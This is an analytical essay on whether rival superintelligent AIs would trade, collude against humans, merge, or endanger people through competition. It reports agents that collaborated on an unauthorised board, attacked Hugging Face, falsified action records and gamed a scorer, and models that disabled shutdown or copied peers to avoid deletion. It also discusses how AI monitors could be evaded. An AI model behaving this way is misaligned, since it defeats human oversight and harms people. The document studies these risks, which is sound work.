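In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked Salib in 2025 why people and AIs would need legal contracts to trade peacefully when reputation already does so much to discourage cheating. If an airline took Filan's money and cancelled his seat, it would have to worry about what he posted online, and suing it would often cost more than the ticket.

Salib agreed that the economy would work much worse without reputation, but he thinks reputation builds on law. An AI today has no legal claim to anything. If the head of OpenAI took all the digital coins in an AI's wallet, the law would regard them as already his. Salib doubts that a company like Apple could do business on those terms. He cites *Order Without Law*, by the law professor Robert Ellickson, which describes communities that manage without courts. These communities tend to be small and close,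 and their members repeatedly make small deals with one another. By contrast, somebody who pays an unknown seller $6,000 for a home battery wants to be able to sue.

Salib's answer concerns trade between humans and AIs, not what AIs would think of one another. But rival superintelligences would fit the conditions he lists very well, because they would be few, interact constantly and remember everything. They might therefore trust one another without courts, while their dealings with eight billion people would still need courts. Salib also accepts that peaceful trade could break down if both sides could foresee a date, fairly soon, when humans would have nothing left to sell.

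### Experiments with language models

In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes reported an experiment in which language models played one of these games. Each of 12 agents started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, a donor decided how much to give to a recipient, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how much the recipient had given the last time it was a donor, and how much the agent it gave to had given before that. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived and passed its strategies on to new agents. The experiment ran for ten generations.

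Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative on average, groups of GPT-4o agents became less so, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved only slightly. The Claude groups succeeded in only three of five runs. The three successful groups began by giving away 50 to 54% of their resources, while the two that failed began at 44 and 47%. With so few runs, this is only weak evidence that early generosity determines the outcome. When agents could spend some of their resources to reduce another agent's, the Claude groups did better but the Gemini groups did worse. Gemini agents punished others in 14% of their encounters, which left everyone with fewer resources.

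*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) describes experiments in which agents could gossip and choose their own partners. Without reputations, the agents exploited one another until cooperation broke down. When they had reputations, cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut their links to exploitative ones. The agents preferred to pass on good news about others, which could make gossip less useful for exposing a dangerous agent.

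*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models cooperate only when it is in their interest, using agents that never met the same partner twice. When nobody else could learn how a donor had behaved, all four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave nothing. When recipients could broadcast a message about the donor, the same models gave in 69 to 100% of cases. They mostly stopped cooperating if the game had a known end, and they generally cooperated less when future payoffs counted for less. So self-interest predicts their behaviour quite well.

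Lying did less damage than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always refused to give, praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. In most cases, the honest agents compared these reports with their own experience and ended up better off than the liars.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the example above, with smaller models. Ordinary chat models often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them, whereas reasoning models tended to take the immediate gain. A short reminder to maximise their total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models more willing to return cooperation. Zhu and colleagues' models needed an incentive to cooperate, and some of the reasoning models in *SODE* apparently also needed a prompt that pointed it out.

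*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lends some support to Salib's preference for contracts. It compared four ways of encouraging cooperation among six models. In one-off games, all the models defected. Contracts that made players compensate one another, and mediators that acted for any player who delegated its decision, worked better than reputation or repeated play. Repeated play helped much less when a model faced a variety of other models. But contracts and mediators both need something outside the game to enforce their terms. Rival superintelligences would have to build that themselves, and could decide whether humans were allowed to use it.

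In all of these games, the victim is a player with the same powers as the agent that cheats it. Two studies look at how models react when someone else is mistreated. *Outraged AI* (2025) had models watch one player divide 30 units with another, either equally or as unfairly as 20 to 10, and let them pay to punish the divider. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used a similar game, in which a model could give up part of a $10 reward to wipe out the divider's earnings. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3 all punished at elevated rates.

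These models paid to punish unfairness that hadn't affected them, which a purely self-interested agent would not do. But punishing an unfair player is different from distrusting it. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), onlookers do rate a donor by how it treats a recipient, and later donors act on that rating. However, the recipient is an ordinary member of the same population and will have its own turn to give.

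No published experiment seems to test whether a model that harms a much weaker third party loses the trust of its peers. Researchers could easily run one by adding a player to the donor game who can receive but never give, and letting the other agents rob it in public. Some of the robbers would first promise to leave that player alone. If the other agents reduced their donations only to robbers that broke a promise, an AI's reputation would protect humans only where it had promised not to harm them.

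## Would rival AIs check one another or act together against humans?

Collusion means that AIs meant to check one another act together instead. If rival AIs can trust one another, they can also agree to deceive people. For example, an AI auditor is useless if it has promised to overlook whatever the AI it audits is hiding.

Drexler suggested in 1988 that AI systems could control other AI systems. His later *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes when he expects this to work, listing conditions that make collusion easier and opposite conditions that make it fragile.

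| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs |
| A plan that survives if some refuse | A plan that fails if anyone refuses |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication between any two | A few narrow channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | One-off decisions that others can't see |
| Shared knowledge of all this | Little knowledge of the situation |

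People could deliberately create most of the conditions on the right, and Drexler thinks they would often have other reasons to do so. For example, someone who wants a good plan would ask several different systems to propose plans and others to look for faults in them. A deceptive plan would get through only if every critic that noticed the deception kept quiet. The critics could work without any memory of earlier tasks, so none of them could reward another for having kept quiet.

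Drexler describes systems that people have arranged and still control. Rival superintelligences acting on their own behalf would mostly fit the left-hand column. There might be only a few of them, they would probably have learned from similar data, and they could communicate freely and interact repeatedly. The main remaining obstacle to acting together would be their different goals.

### Twenty superintelligences

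When Drexler made his argument online in 2022, Yudkowsky replied that people were unlikely to outwit a group of AIs much smarter than themselves. If 20 such AIs could all do better by cooperating with one another, he thought it was hubris to expect them not to. Each could imagine the AIs it might be dealing with, work out what they would do, and cooperate if enough of them would too. They might not even need to exchange messages.

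Yudkowsky didn't expect humans to be able to join the AIs' cooperation, because humans can't predict the AIs well enough to make their own cooperation depend on what the AIs will do. If people understood the AIs that well, they wouldn't need 20 of them, because they could build one that they knew would cooperate with them.

Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something close to a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody would produce a proof, since some possible group of 20 superintelligences must contain one that would betray the rest. He also accepted that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but expected somebody to build stronger ones within months. Drexler wanted to use the weaker systems in the meantime to design defences that would work against the stronger ones.

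Another participant argued that AIs with different long-term goals are bound to be enemies, because one AI loses whatever part of the universe another gains. But they could all lose if humans shut them down. Suppose two AIs each value controlling the universe at 1, and losing it to the other or being shut down at 0. If they killed all humans and then tossed a coin for the universe, each would expect 0.5. If they left humans alone, with a 30% chance that humans would shut both down before the coin toss, each would expect only 0.35. Both would prefer to attack, even though each wants the whole universe for itself.

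Two AIs would have no common interest if their goals were exact opposites, so that anything good for one was equally bad for the other. Somebody suggested building AIs like that. Yudkowsky conceded that one of them might have a reason to betray the other, but he thought building them would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods provide.

One researcher took a middle view. He found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups of AIs, but sided with Yudkowsky about two AIs with few constraints, such as a pair that debate each other in front of a human judge. He thought such a pair would become almost certain to collude as they grew more capable.

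A plot could be harder to keep secret when more AIs are involved. Suppose each AI has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others, and one informer is enough to stop it. Two AIs would succeed 90% of the time, 20 AIs 36% of the time, and 200 AIs almost never. But 200 copies of one model might all make the same choice, in which case they would succeed 95% of the time. Variety matters more here than the number of AIs, which is why Drexler asks for both.

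Humans can also offer an informer less when the plot is larger. Suppose the plotters have a 60% chance of winning resources worth 100, which they would split equally. With two plotters, each expects 30, so humans would have to offer more than 30 to get one to inform. With 200 plotters, each expects 0.3. The informer also has to believe that humans will pay and can protect it from the other plotters. Warning humans is useful only while the AIs still fear them.

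### Cooperating by reading each other's code

Yudkowsky's view has some support from mathematics. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, two AIs get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while one that defects against a cooperative partner gets 5. If they will never meet again, both defect. The result can change if each AI can read the other's code before it chooses.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this situation in 2004. In his model, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

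The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this idea to work by McAfee in 1984. If both players submit the program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that this approach is brittle, because two programs that follow exactly the same rule will defect against each other if their programmers wrote them slightly differently. Programs from rival companies would never be identical, so they would defect against each other.

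A more flexible program could run its opponent's program and copy whatever it does. But if both players submit this program, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither reaches a decision. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes avoiding this loop by having the program sometimes cooperate without running its opponent's program.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, both use this program with a 5% chance of cooperating without looking. A's program first draws a random number to decide whether to cooperate immediately. If it doesn't, it runs B's program to see how B would treat A. The simulated B also has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately, and otherwise it runs A's program, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain is certain to end and contains 20 programs on average. The last program always cooperates, and each earlier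 program copies the move of the one after it, so A cooperates too. B chooses in the same way, so both cooperate and get 3.

If B switched to a program that always defects, A would cooperate only 5% of the time. B would then get

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2

which is much less than 3, so B has no reason to switch. The price is that A sometimes cooperates with a cheat.

Barasz and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, avoid this drawback with a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable in the system, then S is true", it can also prove the statement S itself.

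If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each FairBot could find it. The proof would show that the other cooperates, so both would in fact cooperate. The formal system can prove each step of this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both FairBots cooperate. If the FairBots can search for long enough, they find this proof and cooperate.

FairBots can cooperate without being copies of each other, even if their programmers used different languages or gave them somewhat different systems of logic. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a FairBot and the program that sometimes cooperates without looking also cooperate with each other. Two AIs could therefore reach an agreement without having the same design or settling on a method in advance.

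Humans are at a disadvantage in this kind of game because they have no source code to share. A FairBot defects if it can't prove that the other player will cooperate, so humans could be left out of the agreement without any AI deciding to exclude them. Always cooperating might not help humans either. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBots and other PrudentBots but defects against a program that always cooperates, because it can do so without being punished.

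### When the code is hidden or too complicated

This assumes that each AI can read the program the other will run, but an AI could show a rival one program and run another. Even if the rival saw the right program, it would still have to prove how that program will behave, and nobody knows how to do that for the enormous arrays of numbers that make up today's AIs.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that letting two AIs read each other's code makes no difference if both can cheat without being noticed. An AI can cheat in this way if it can replace any program it has submitted with one that looks the same to its opponent but makes whatever move the AI chooses. The opponent then can't reward cooperation or punish defection, because it sees the same thing in both cases, so both AIs defect in a one-off prisoner's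 dilemma. Testing an AI instead of reading its code has a similar weakness, since an AI that recognises the tests can behave well in them and do what it likes afterwards.

An AI also needs a policy for code that is honest but too complicated to check. It could defect unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, or cooperate unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when an AI with the first policy meets one with the second, the first defects and the second cooperates, however long they search. Cooperating by default is therefore risky. But if AIs defect by default, some willing AIs will fail to cooperate because they run out of time to find a proof.

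AIs may not need to be certain about each other to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which the more successful programs became more common. When each program knew exactly which program it was facing, every population ended up cooperating fully, although universal defection would also have been stable. In other runs, each program received only partial information about its opponent. One group of programs cooperated if they assigned at least an 80% probability to facing a program they were designed to cooperate with. These programs all ended up defecting when the information removed 47% of their uncertainty about the opponent, but all cooperated when it removed 48%.

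Programs that required only 50% confidence before cooperating needed less information. They began to cooperate when it removed 14% of the uncertainty, or 7% when it came from the structure of the code instead of the programs' behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed complete information. The sharp switch to cooperation partly depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, programs with a lot of information still cooperate, but they don't all start at a single point. The programs were also tiny and came from a collection that the researchers chose, so the 48% isn't a forecast for superintelligences. Still, the result suggests that AIs might need only a little more information about one another to go from defecting to colluding.

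Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read one another's strategies. They gave the models 239 short programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were replaced with meaningless ones, and 84% when nearly every other name in the code was scrambled too. The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

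Being right 88% of the time might be enough for small trades, but rival superintelligences dividing up the world would lose far more from a betrayal. On the other hand, o4-mini is an old model, and a superintelligence would presumably read short programs without mistakes. Reading another superintelligence would be harder, and it might not be able to do that.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs for repeated games. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and a third group to deceive when it helped. Only the third group's programs used feints, but they didn't do much better than their opponents, who could read each program before writing their next one. This supports Drexler in one respect, because copies of the same model competed when they had different instructions. However, the games gave them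 no opportunity to act together against the researchers.

### Merging

Two AIs that can't rely on each other's promises might replace themselves with a single successor that pursues a mixture of their goals, so that neither remains to break the agreement. AI 2027 describes a limited version of this, in which two superintelligences build a treaty enforcer together but continue to exist.

The successor's goals would depend on how strong each AI was before the merger. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a war against B, and the war would destroy 20% of their combined resources. If they fight, A can expect to end up with 56% of the original resources and B with 24%. A merger saves the other 20%. If they split that equally, the successor should spend 66% of the resources on A's goal and 34% on B's.

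Writing those shares into a goal is harder than it looks. Suppose A wants paperclips and B wants staples, and both cost the same to make. If the successor tried to maximise 0.66 times the number of paperclips plus 0.34 times the number of staples, it would make only paperclips, since each one counts for more. B would never agree to that. It might accept a successor that maximised

paperclips^0.66 × staples^0.34

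because this successor would spend exactly 34% of its resources on staples. Some pairs of AIs could do better still. Grace's example of one AI that wants everything red and another that wants everything to be a cube could end in a successor that makes red cubes, giving both of them everything they want.

Humans could live very well on a tiny share in such a merger. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so 0.1% of that light would be about two million times what now reaches the planet. An AI that cared about humans even slightly could insist on this share with little loss to its other goals. But if none of the merging AIs cared about humans or needed them, nothing in the bargain would give humans even 0.1%, and after the merger humans would have no rival AI to turn to for help.

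A merger requires both AIs to trust the successor, but either could hide a back door in it, a secret instruction that lets its author take control later. In the example, suppose a back door would leave the other AI with nothing. A gets 66% from an honest merger and expects 56% from war, so it should refuse to merge if it thinks there is more than a 15% chance that B has hidden a back door. B expects only 24% from war, so it should refuse if it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that A has hidden one. A, the stronger AI, tolerates less risk because it expects more from war. Both would accept more risk if war were more destructive. If war would destroy half of the resources, A would accept up to a 42% chance of a back door.

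Both AIs would inspect the successor before switching it on, but an AI as clever as its inspector may be able to hide something from it. Either could also keep a secret copy of itself outside the merger, with enough computing power to start again. These risks would be greatest between AIs with very different designs, which are also the most likely to be real rivals.

### Getting humans into the agreement

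Like Bostrom's shared code of conduct, an agreement among AIs would protect humans only if it covered humans. The AIs could then inspect one another for plans to attack people, and a joint enforcer could stop any AI that tried. If the agreement left humans out, the AIs would use the same inspections to find any AI that might warn humans, and the enforcer would stop anyone who tried to defend them.

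Game theory doesn't determine whether rival superintelligences would agree to leave humans a continent or a few square metres. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure against hostile opponents. If humans could secure almost nothing against hostile superintelligences, that condition guarantees them almost nothing, and the AIs could settle on either agreement.

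So humans would need something to bargain with. At the moment they have a great deal, since they own the data centres and power stations and can still shut AIs down. Suppose two AIs could attack humans together, with a 60% chance of dividing the world's resources equally and a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. Each AI would get 30% of the resources on average. If humans offered each slightly more than 30% for keeping the peace, both would accept, and humans would keep almost 40%. If the attack had a 99% chance of success, humans could keep less than 1%, so they would do much better to negotiate before an attack became that likely to succeed.

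The offer has to be believable. If the AIs thought there was only an even chance that people would keep their word, humans would have to promise each of them more than 60% of the world, which is impossible with two AIs. People who had repeatedly kept small promises to AIs might be able to secure peace by promising a smaller share than people who had broken such promises.

Since nobody can read a human mind, people might do better to negotiate through an AI whose code other AIs could inspect. It could cooperate with AIs that spare humans and act against those that don't, and the other AIs could check that it would do both. This would bring humans into the kind of agreement that FairBots can make. But people would first have to build a representative that was loyal to them and as capable as the AIs on the other side. Yudkowsky would say that anyone who can do this has already solved the main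 problem. Building one loyal representative may still be easier than making every AI loyal, because the other AIs could be entirely selfish.

AIs would probably find it easier to make deals with one another than with humans. They could simulate each other's decisions, negotiate in seconds, and understand any system they built to enforce a deal. Hidden information and back doors make this less certain, but they are usually worse problems for a deal with humans. If one superintelligence can't tell whether another has hidden something in its code, people are even less likely to be able to tell. These problems could prevent an agreement among AIs without making one with humans any more likely.

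An AI that exposes a plot, by contrast, needs someone to tell. As Grace observed, plotters have to approach potential allies, any of whom might report them. If a plotter has to approach ten AIs and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that none will is only 60%. If the plotter can first read their code and choose ten that each have only a 0.5% chance of reporting it, its chance of avoiding exposure rises to 95%. Keeping AIs from inspecting one another would therefore make plots riskier, and Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers should control what AIs can learn about each other. Such limits would protect people only while people still ran the systems. They would also make honest agreements among AIs harder, including agreements to protect humans.

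AIs that follow Yudkowsky's reasoning might not need to recruit anyone, because each could work out that the others would cooperate. They would still have to choose the same plan. Suppose the critics in Drexler's system can't communicate with one another, but each knows that the others would like to deceive people. If several lies would work equally well, the critics need a focal point, such as the most obvious lie, or their stories won't match. Superintelligences would be much better than we are at finding a focal point, although people could make it harder by giving each critic different information.

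### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of AIs acting together without permission happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and one of them, Greenblatt (2026), published a summary under the same title.

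About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and helped one another cheat on a test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting their cheating.

Some of the agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the group could find out how the scorer would respond. Duclaux and colleagues say this looks irrational for a self-interested player, because the agent gave up its own chance of success and the others benefited.

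However, nearly all of these agents were copies of one another. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and Greenblatt estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%. Copies that care about the group's success, or expect one another to reason the same way, can have good reasons to sacrifice themselves. The incident is therefore much better evidence about how copies of one model treat one another than about whether rivals with different goals would collude.

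It is also hard to count the incident as a refutation of Drexler, even though it involved many agents. The agents were very similar and could communicate, and their plan didn't need all of them to take part. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to join, but this didn't stop the others. The incident still exposes a practical weakness in Drexler's proposal, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. A designer may believe that a system meets the conditions in the right-hand column when it meets those on the left. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents in training had been using such boards since May.

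The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of an agent's actions, though the ones they saw were all tests that were easy to spot. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. Still, an AI that learns to falsify its records to fool a machine could use the same method on a person. The investigation covered one week of the agents' behaviour and didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards.

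### Models that protect other models

AIs may sometimes side with one another even when they have nothing obvious to gain. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where people were about to shut down another AI. Nobody asked the models to protect the other AI, and they knew only that it existed and how it had behaved towards them. All eight sometimes tried to save it. They introduced errors into their work, disabled the shutdown process, pretended to comply, or tried to copy the other AI to another computer.

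The models did this more often for an AI that had cooperated with them, in up to 99% of cases, the highest rate in the study. But they also protected AIs they recognised as uncooperative. When another AI was present, they tried harder to avoid being shut down themselves.

Self-interest doesn't easily explain these results, since a purely selfish rival might be glad to see a competitor shut down. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be imitating the way humans protect one another, might dislike harming other agents in general, or might feel something like solidarity with other AIs. A general reluctance to harm others would protect people as well as AIs, but solidarity among AIs would make them less likely to inform on one another, and collusion could then spread even between models with different goals.

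The study's abstract describes the other AI as a peer, which could mean a copy or a model from another company. If a model protects only its own copies, a mixed group of AIs might still check one another. If it protects a competitor's model just as readily, using AIs from different companies would give people less protection than Drexler hopes. Even then, the models were protecting another AI from being shut down, and joining that AI in an attack on humans would be a much bigger step.

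## When does competition between AIs make harm to humans more likely?

AIs may leave humans out of the agreements they make with one another, but failing to agree could also endanger humans. An AI might kill people to stop them from building a new rival or helping an existing one. People could also die as a side effect of a war between AIs. Even without a war, competing AIs could gradually take the land, energy and income that people live on.

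### Removing the people who could build a rival

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a pseudonymous writer called A. Nobody argues that an AI that had defeated every other AI would still not be safe, because another threat could appear for as long as humans do AI research. Its safest strategy would then be to remove humanity.

This motive makes an attack harder to deter. In the worked example from the first section, an AI gains 1 by taking humans' resources, spends 0.2 on the attack and could lose 100 if another AI punishes it. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that people would build a new AI that destroys everything the first AI has. Preventing this is worth another 10, so the gain rises from 1 to 11, and the chance of punishment needed to deter the attack rises from 0.8% to 10.8%.

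But killing people removes the danger only if nobody else can build a new rival. Suppose humans account for only 1 percentage point of the 10%, and other superintelligences account for the rest. Killing everyone then prevents an expected loss of 1 instead of 10, and the threshold falls to 1.8%. Superintelligences would presumably be much better than people at building AIs, so the motive to kill people should be weak once several superintelligences exist. It would be strongest for a lone AI whose next competitor would probably come from a human laboratory.

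A lone AI could also take the less violent option of guarding the chip factories and data centres that a new superintelligence would need. People would lose control of the technology but would not necessarily die. An AI with rivals might not have this option, because the others would try to stop it from taking over the world's chip supply.

The writer A. Nobody expects AIs to fight one another before they attack humans. Killing everyone would take enormous numbers of machines on every continent and years of searching for survivors, whereas one well-planned attack might destroy an AI. An AI that attacked humans first would be using up resources on the weaker threat while the stronger ones watched. If this is right, people are safer while several AIs remain than after one of them has won.

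### Humans as a rival's supporters

As long as an AI depends on people to run its power stations, its rivals can weaken it by killing those people. Britain bombed German cities in the Second World War partly to break the morale of industrial workers.

Suppose AIs A and B each have a strength of 100, and humans contribute 10 of A's strength and 30 of B's. If all humans died, A would have 90 and B would have 70. A has a reason to attack humans because it would gain an advantage over B, even though it would lose some strength itself. If both AIs depended on humans equally, neither would gain an advantage, and if A depended on them more, it would have a reason to protect them. The danger comes from the AI that depends on humans less, and it ends once the other AI depends on them just as little.

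A might do better to win over B's human supporters than to kill them. Suppose their help is worth 10 to whichever AI has it. Killing them takes 10 from B, while persuading them to change sides also adds 10 to A. B could respond with a better offer, and the two AIs would then compete for human support as political parties compete for votes. But this works only while people have something to contribute and are free to change sides. They would also have to get their reward early, or trust the winner to provide it after it no longer needs them.

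An AI that cares about humans could put them in danger in a different way. Suppose B cares about a group of people and would lose 50 if they died. Its rival A could threaten to kill them unless B gave up resources worth 20, and B would lose less by giving in. A might have ignored these people if nobody had cared about them. A would prefer not to kill them, since it couldn't use them as leverage again, but it might do so to make its next threat believable. B could protect them by making clear in advance that it would never give in, provided A believed it.

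### Side effects of a war between AIs

People could also die in a war between AIs even if neither side wanted to harm them. An AI needs electricity, chips and communications, while people need electricity as well as food, clean water and breathable air. If a war filled the sky with soot, a superintelligence could switch from solar to nuclear power, but crops would fail.

In an essay, the writer A. Nobody imagines a war between AIs that humans would barely notice. An advanced AI would stop working, and its engineers would find no cause. There might be unexplained surges in electricity use or some failures in public services. Such a war would be fairly safe for bystanders. However, the attacker would have to destroy every backup, and the essay suggests that it might use drones, hacked industrial robots and people it had manipulated to reach the ones kept offline. If the backups were spread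 over a thousand buildings in different cities, people might soon notice the war.

Even a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose there is a 2% chance of war between AIs each year, and one war in five kills most people. The yearly risk is 0.4%, and over 50 years it comes to

1 − 0.996^50

or about 18%. If the chance of war were only 0.2% a year, the total would be 2%. Fear of punishment can reduce these figures by making war less likely, but once a war has begun it won't protect people whom nobody is trying to hurt. They would be safer if the AIs kept their equipment far from cities and didn't share power grids with them.

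### What an AI can spare in a race

Competition could also hurt people in peacetime if an AI that left them anything fell behind one that left them nothing. How far it fell behind would depend on the kind of protection it gave them.

Suppose two equally large AIs each double their resources every month by reinvesting everything they have. If one starts always leaving 5% of its resources to humans, it reinvests only 95% and grows by 0.95 doublings a month. After 20 months it has doubled 19 times and its rival 20 times, so it is half its rival's size. After 200 months it is ten doublings behind, or about a thousandth of its rival's size.

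Now suppose it sets aside a fixed reserve instead, equal to 5% of what it owns at the start. As the AI grows, the reserve's share of its resources roughly halves every month. Counting the loss month by month gives

5% + 2.5% + 1.25% + ... = 10%

of a doubling, which would leave the AI about 7% smaller than its rival. This slightly overstates the loss, because the share also shrinks during each month. The exact figure is 5%, since the other 95% of the AI's resources doubles as fast as anything its rival owns.

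| Months | Size compared with rival if it always leaves 5% | Size compared with rival if it keeps a fixed reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 95% |
| 60 | 12.5% | 95% |
| 120 | 1.6% | 95% |

An AI in an all-out race can therefore let people keep what they have without falling too far behind, but it can't do the same while giving them a constant share of its growth. The developer discussed earlier, whose software was 26% better than its competitor's, still had reason to fear the competitor, so a 5% disadvantage would rarely be fatal. A reserve that included the world's farmland and the sunlight falling on it might be enough for everyone to live on. A basic income that kept pace with the whole economy would be much harder to sustain unless every AI contributed.

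The AI could also reinvest everything during the race and give humans 5% when it is over. This wouldn't slow it down, and after 20 months the 5% would be worth about 50,000 times everything the AI owned at the start. But people would have to survive until then, and the AI would have to keep its promise when it no longer needed them. Setting aside a fixed reserve for humans now and giving them a share later would provide for them in both periods, at little disadvantage to the AI.

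A fixed reserve for humans becomes small relative to what the AIs hold only if they have room to grow elsewhere. Suppose they fill the Earth before they can expand into space, and each ends up with ten times as much as the reserve. Whichever one takes the reserve grows by 10%, and that gain won't shrink while they are confined to Earth. People might be in the greatest danger when the AIs have run out of land and energy on Earth but can't yet get much from elsewhere.

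Falling behind also matters less if the larger AI can't take what the smaller one has. An AI half as large as its rival can still protect people if attacking it is difficult enough. In a comment on a talk by Joe Carlsmith about competition with "locusts", AIs that care only about growing, one reader guessed there is about an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space. By that estimate, making no effort to keep up with the locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average.

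### Selection between AIs

Competition can make AIs less generous on average even if no individual AI changes. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AIs will evolve by natural selection, which doesn't require biology. It requires only three conditions, formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Companies already customise AIs for different purposes, base new models on old ones and copy the designs that sell.

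Suppose half of all AI resources belong to AIs that always leave 5% to humans, and half to AIs that leave nothing, so the average is 2.5%. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to extend Darwin's theory beyond biology, describes how an average changes through selection. If z is the share an AI leaves to humans and w is the factor by which it grows, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

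where Cov(w, z), the covariance, is negative if more generous AIs grow more slowly. Here the generous AIs grow by a factor of 1.93 in the first month and the others by 2, which lowers the average from 2.5% to 2.46%. After 20 months it is 1.7%, and after 100 months only 0.15%. Every AI is still treating humans as it always did, but the generous ones own just 3% of the resources.

Hendrycks expects the same process to weaken other safeguards. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to make more money. An AI that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. He calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this.

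Hendrycks also considers whether evolution might produce kindness in AIs, as it sometimes does in animals such as vampire bats, which share blood with hungry members of their group. Animals often help those who can repay them or who carry the same genes. AIs could repay one another long after humans had nothing to offer, and they would be far more closely related to one another than to people. He remarks that we are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Groups that include humans might also lose to groups made up only of AIs, once people no longer improved the group's decisions.

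The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection doesn't always favour selfishness. People with foresight can select AIs for docility and obedience, as breeders did with domestic animals, and may do so even in a ruthless market. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger to human societies if they have "gone feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision and compete with one another as wild animals do.

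The disagreement is largely about who selects AIs and for how long. Today customers and developers do, which supports the comparison with breeding. But as Hendrycks points out, they may end up rewarding AIs that only appear useful, a problem dog breeders don't have because dogs don't understand what breeders want well enough to fake it. Later, superintelligences may choose their own successors, and human preferences might then no longer matter.

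Selection among superintelligences could still be weak. An AI that wants its goals to survive would check that its successors share them, and it could compare digital copies for errors in a way that isn't possible with genes. If all the AIs left humans the same fixed reserve and reliably passed this policy on, there would be no differences for selection to act on. The calculation above also assumes a permanent 5% disadvantage. If the disadvantage shrank to almost nothing, selection against it would soon nearly stop.

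### Harm with no culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how humanity could die out without any single person or AI being responsible. In his main story, companies start using AI to manage their staff, and those that don't fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and other industries trade more and more with one another until they no longer need outside suppliers. They replace their human workers, who get very generous retirement packages.

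At first people are delighted, because goods are cheap and plentiful. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and nobody can show in court that customers have suffered. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

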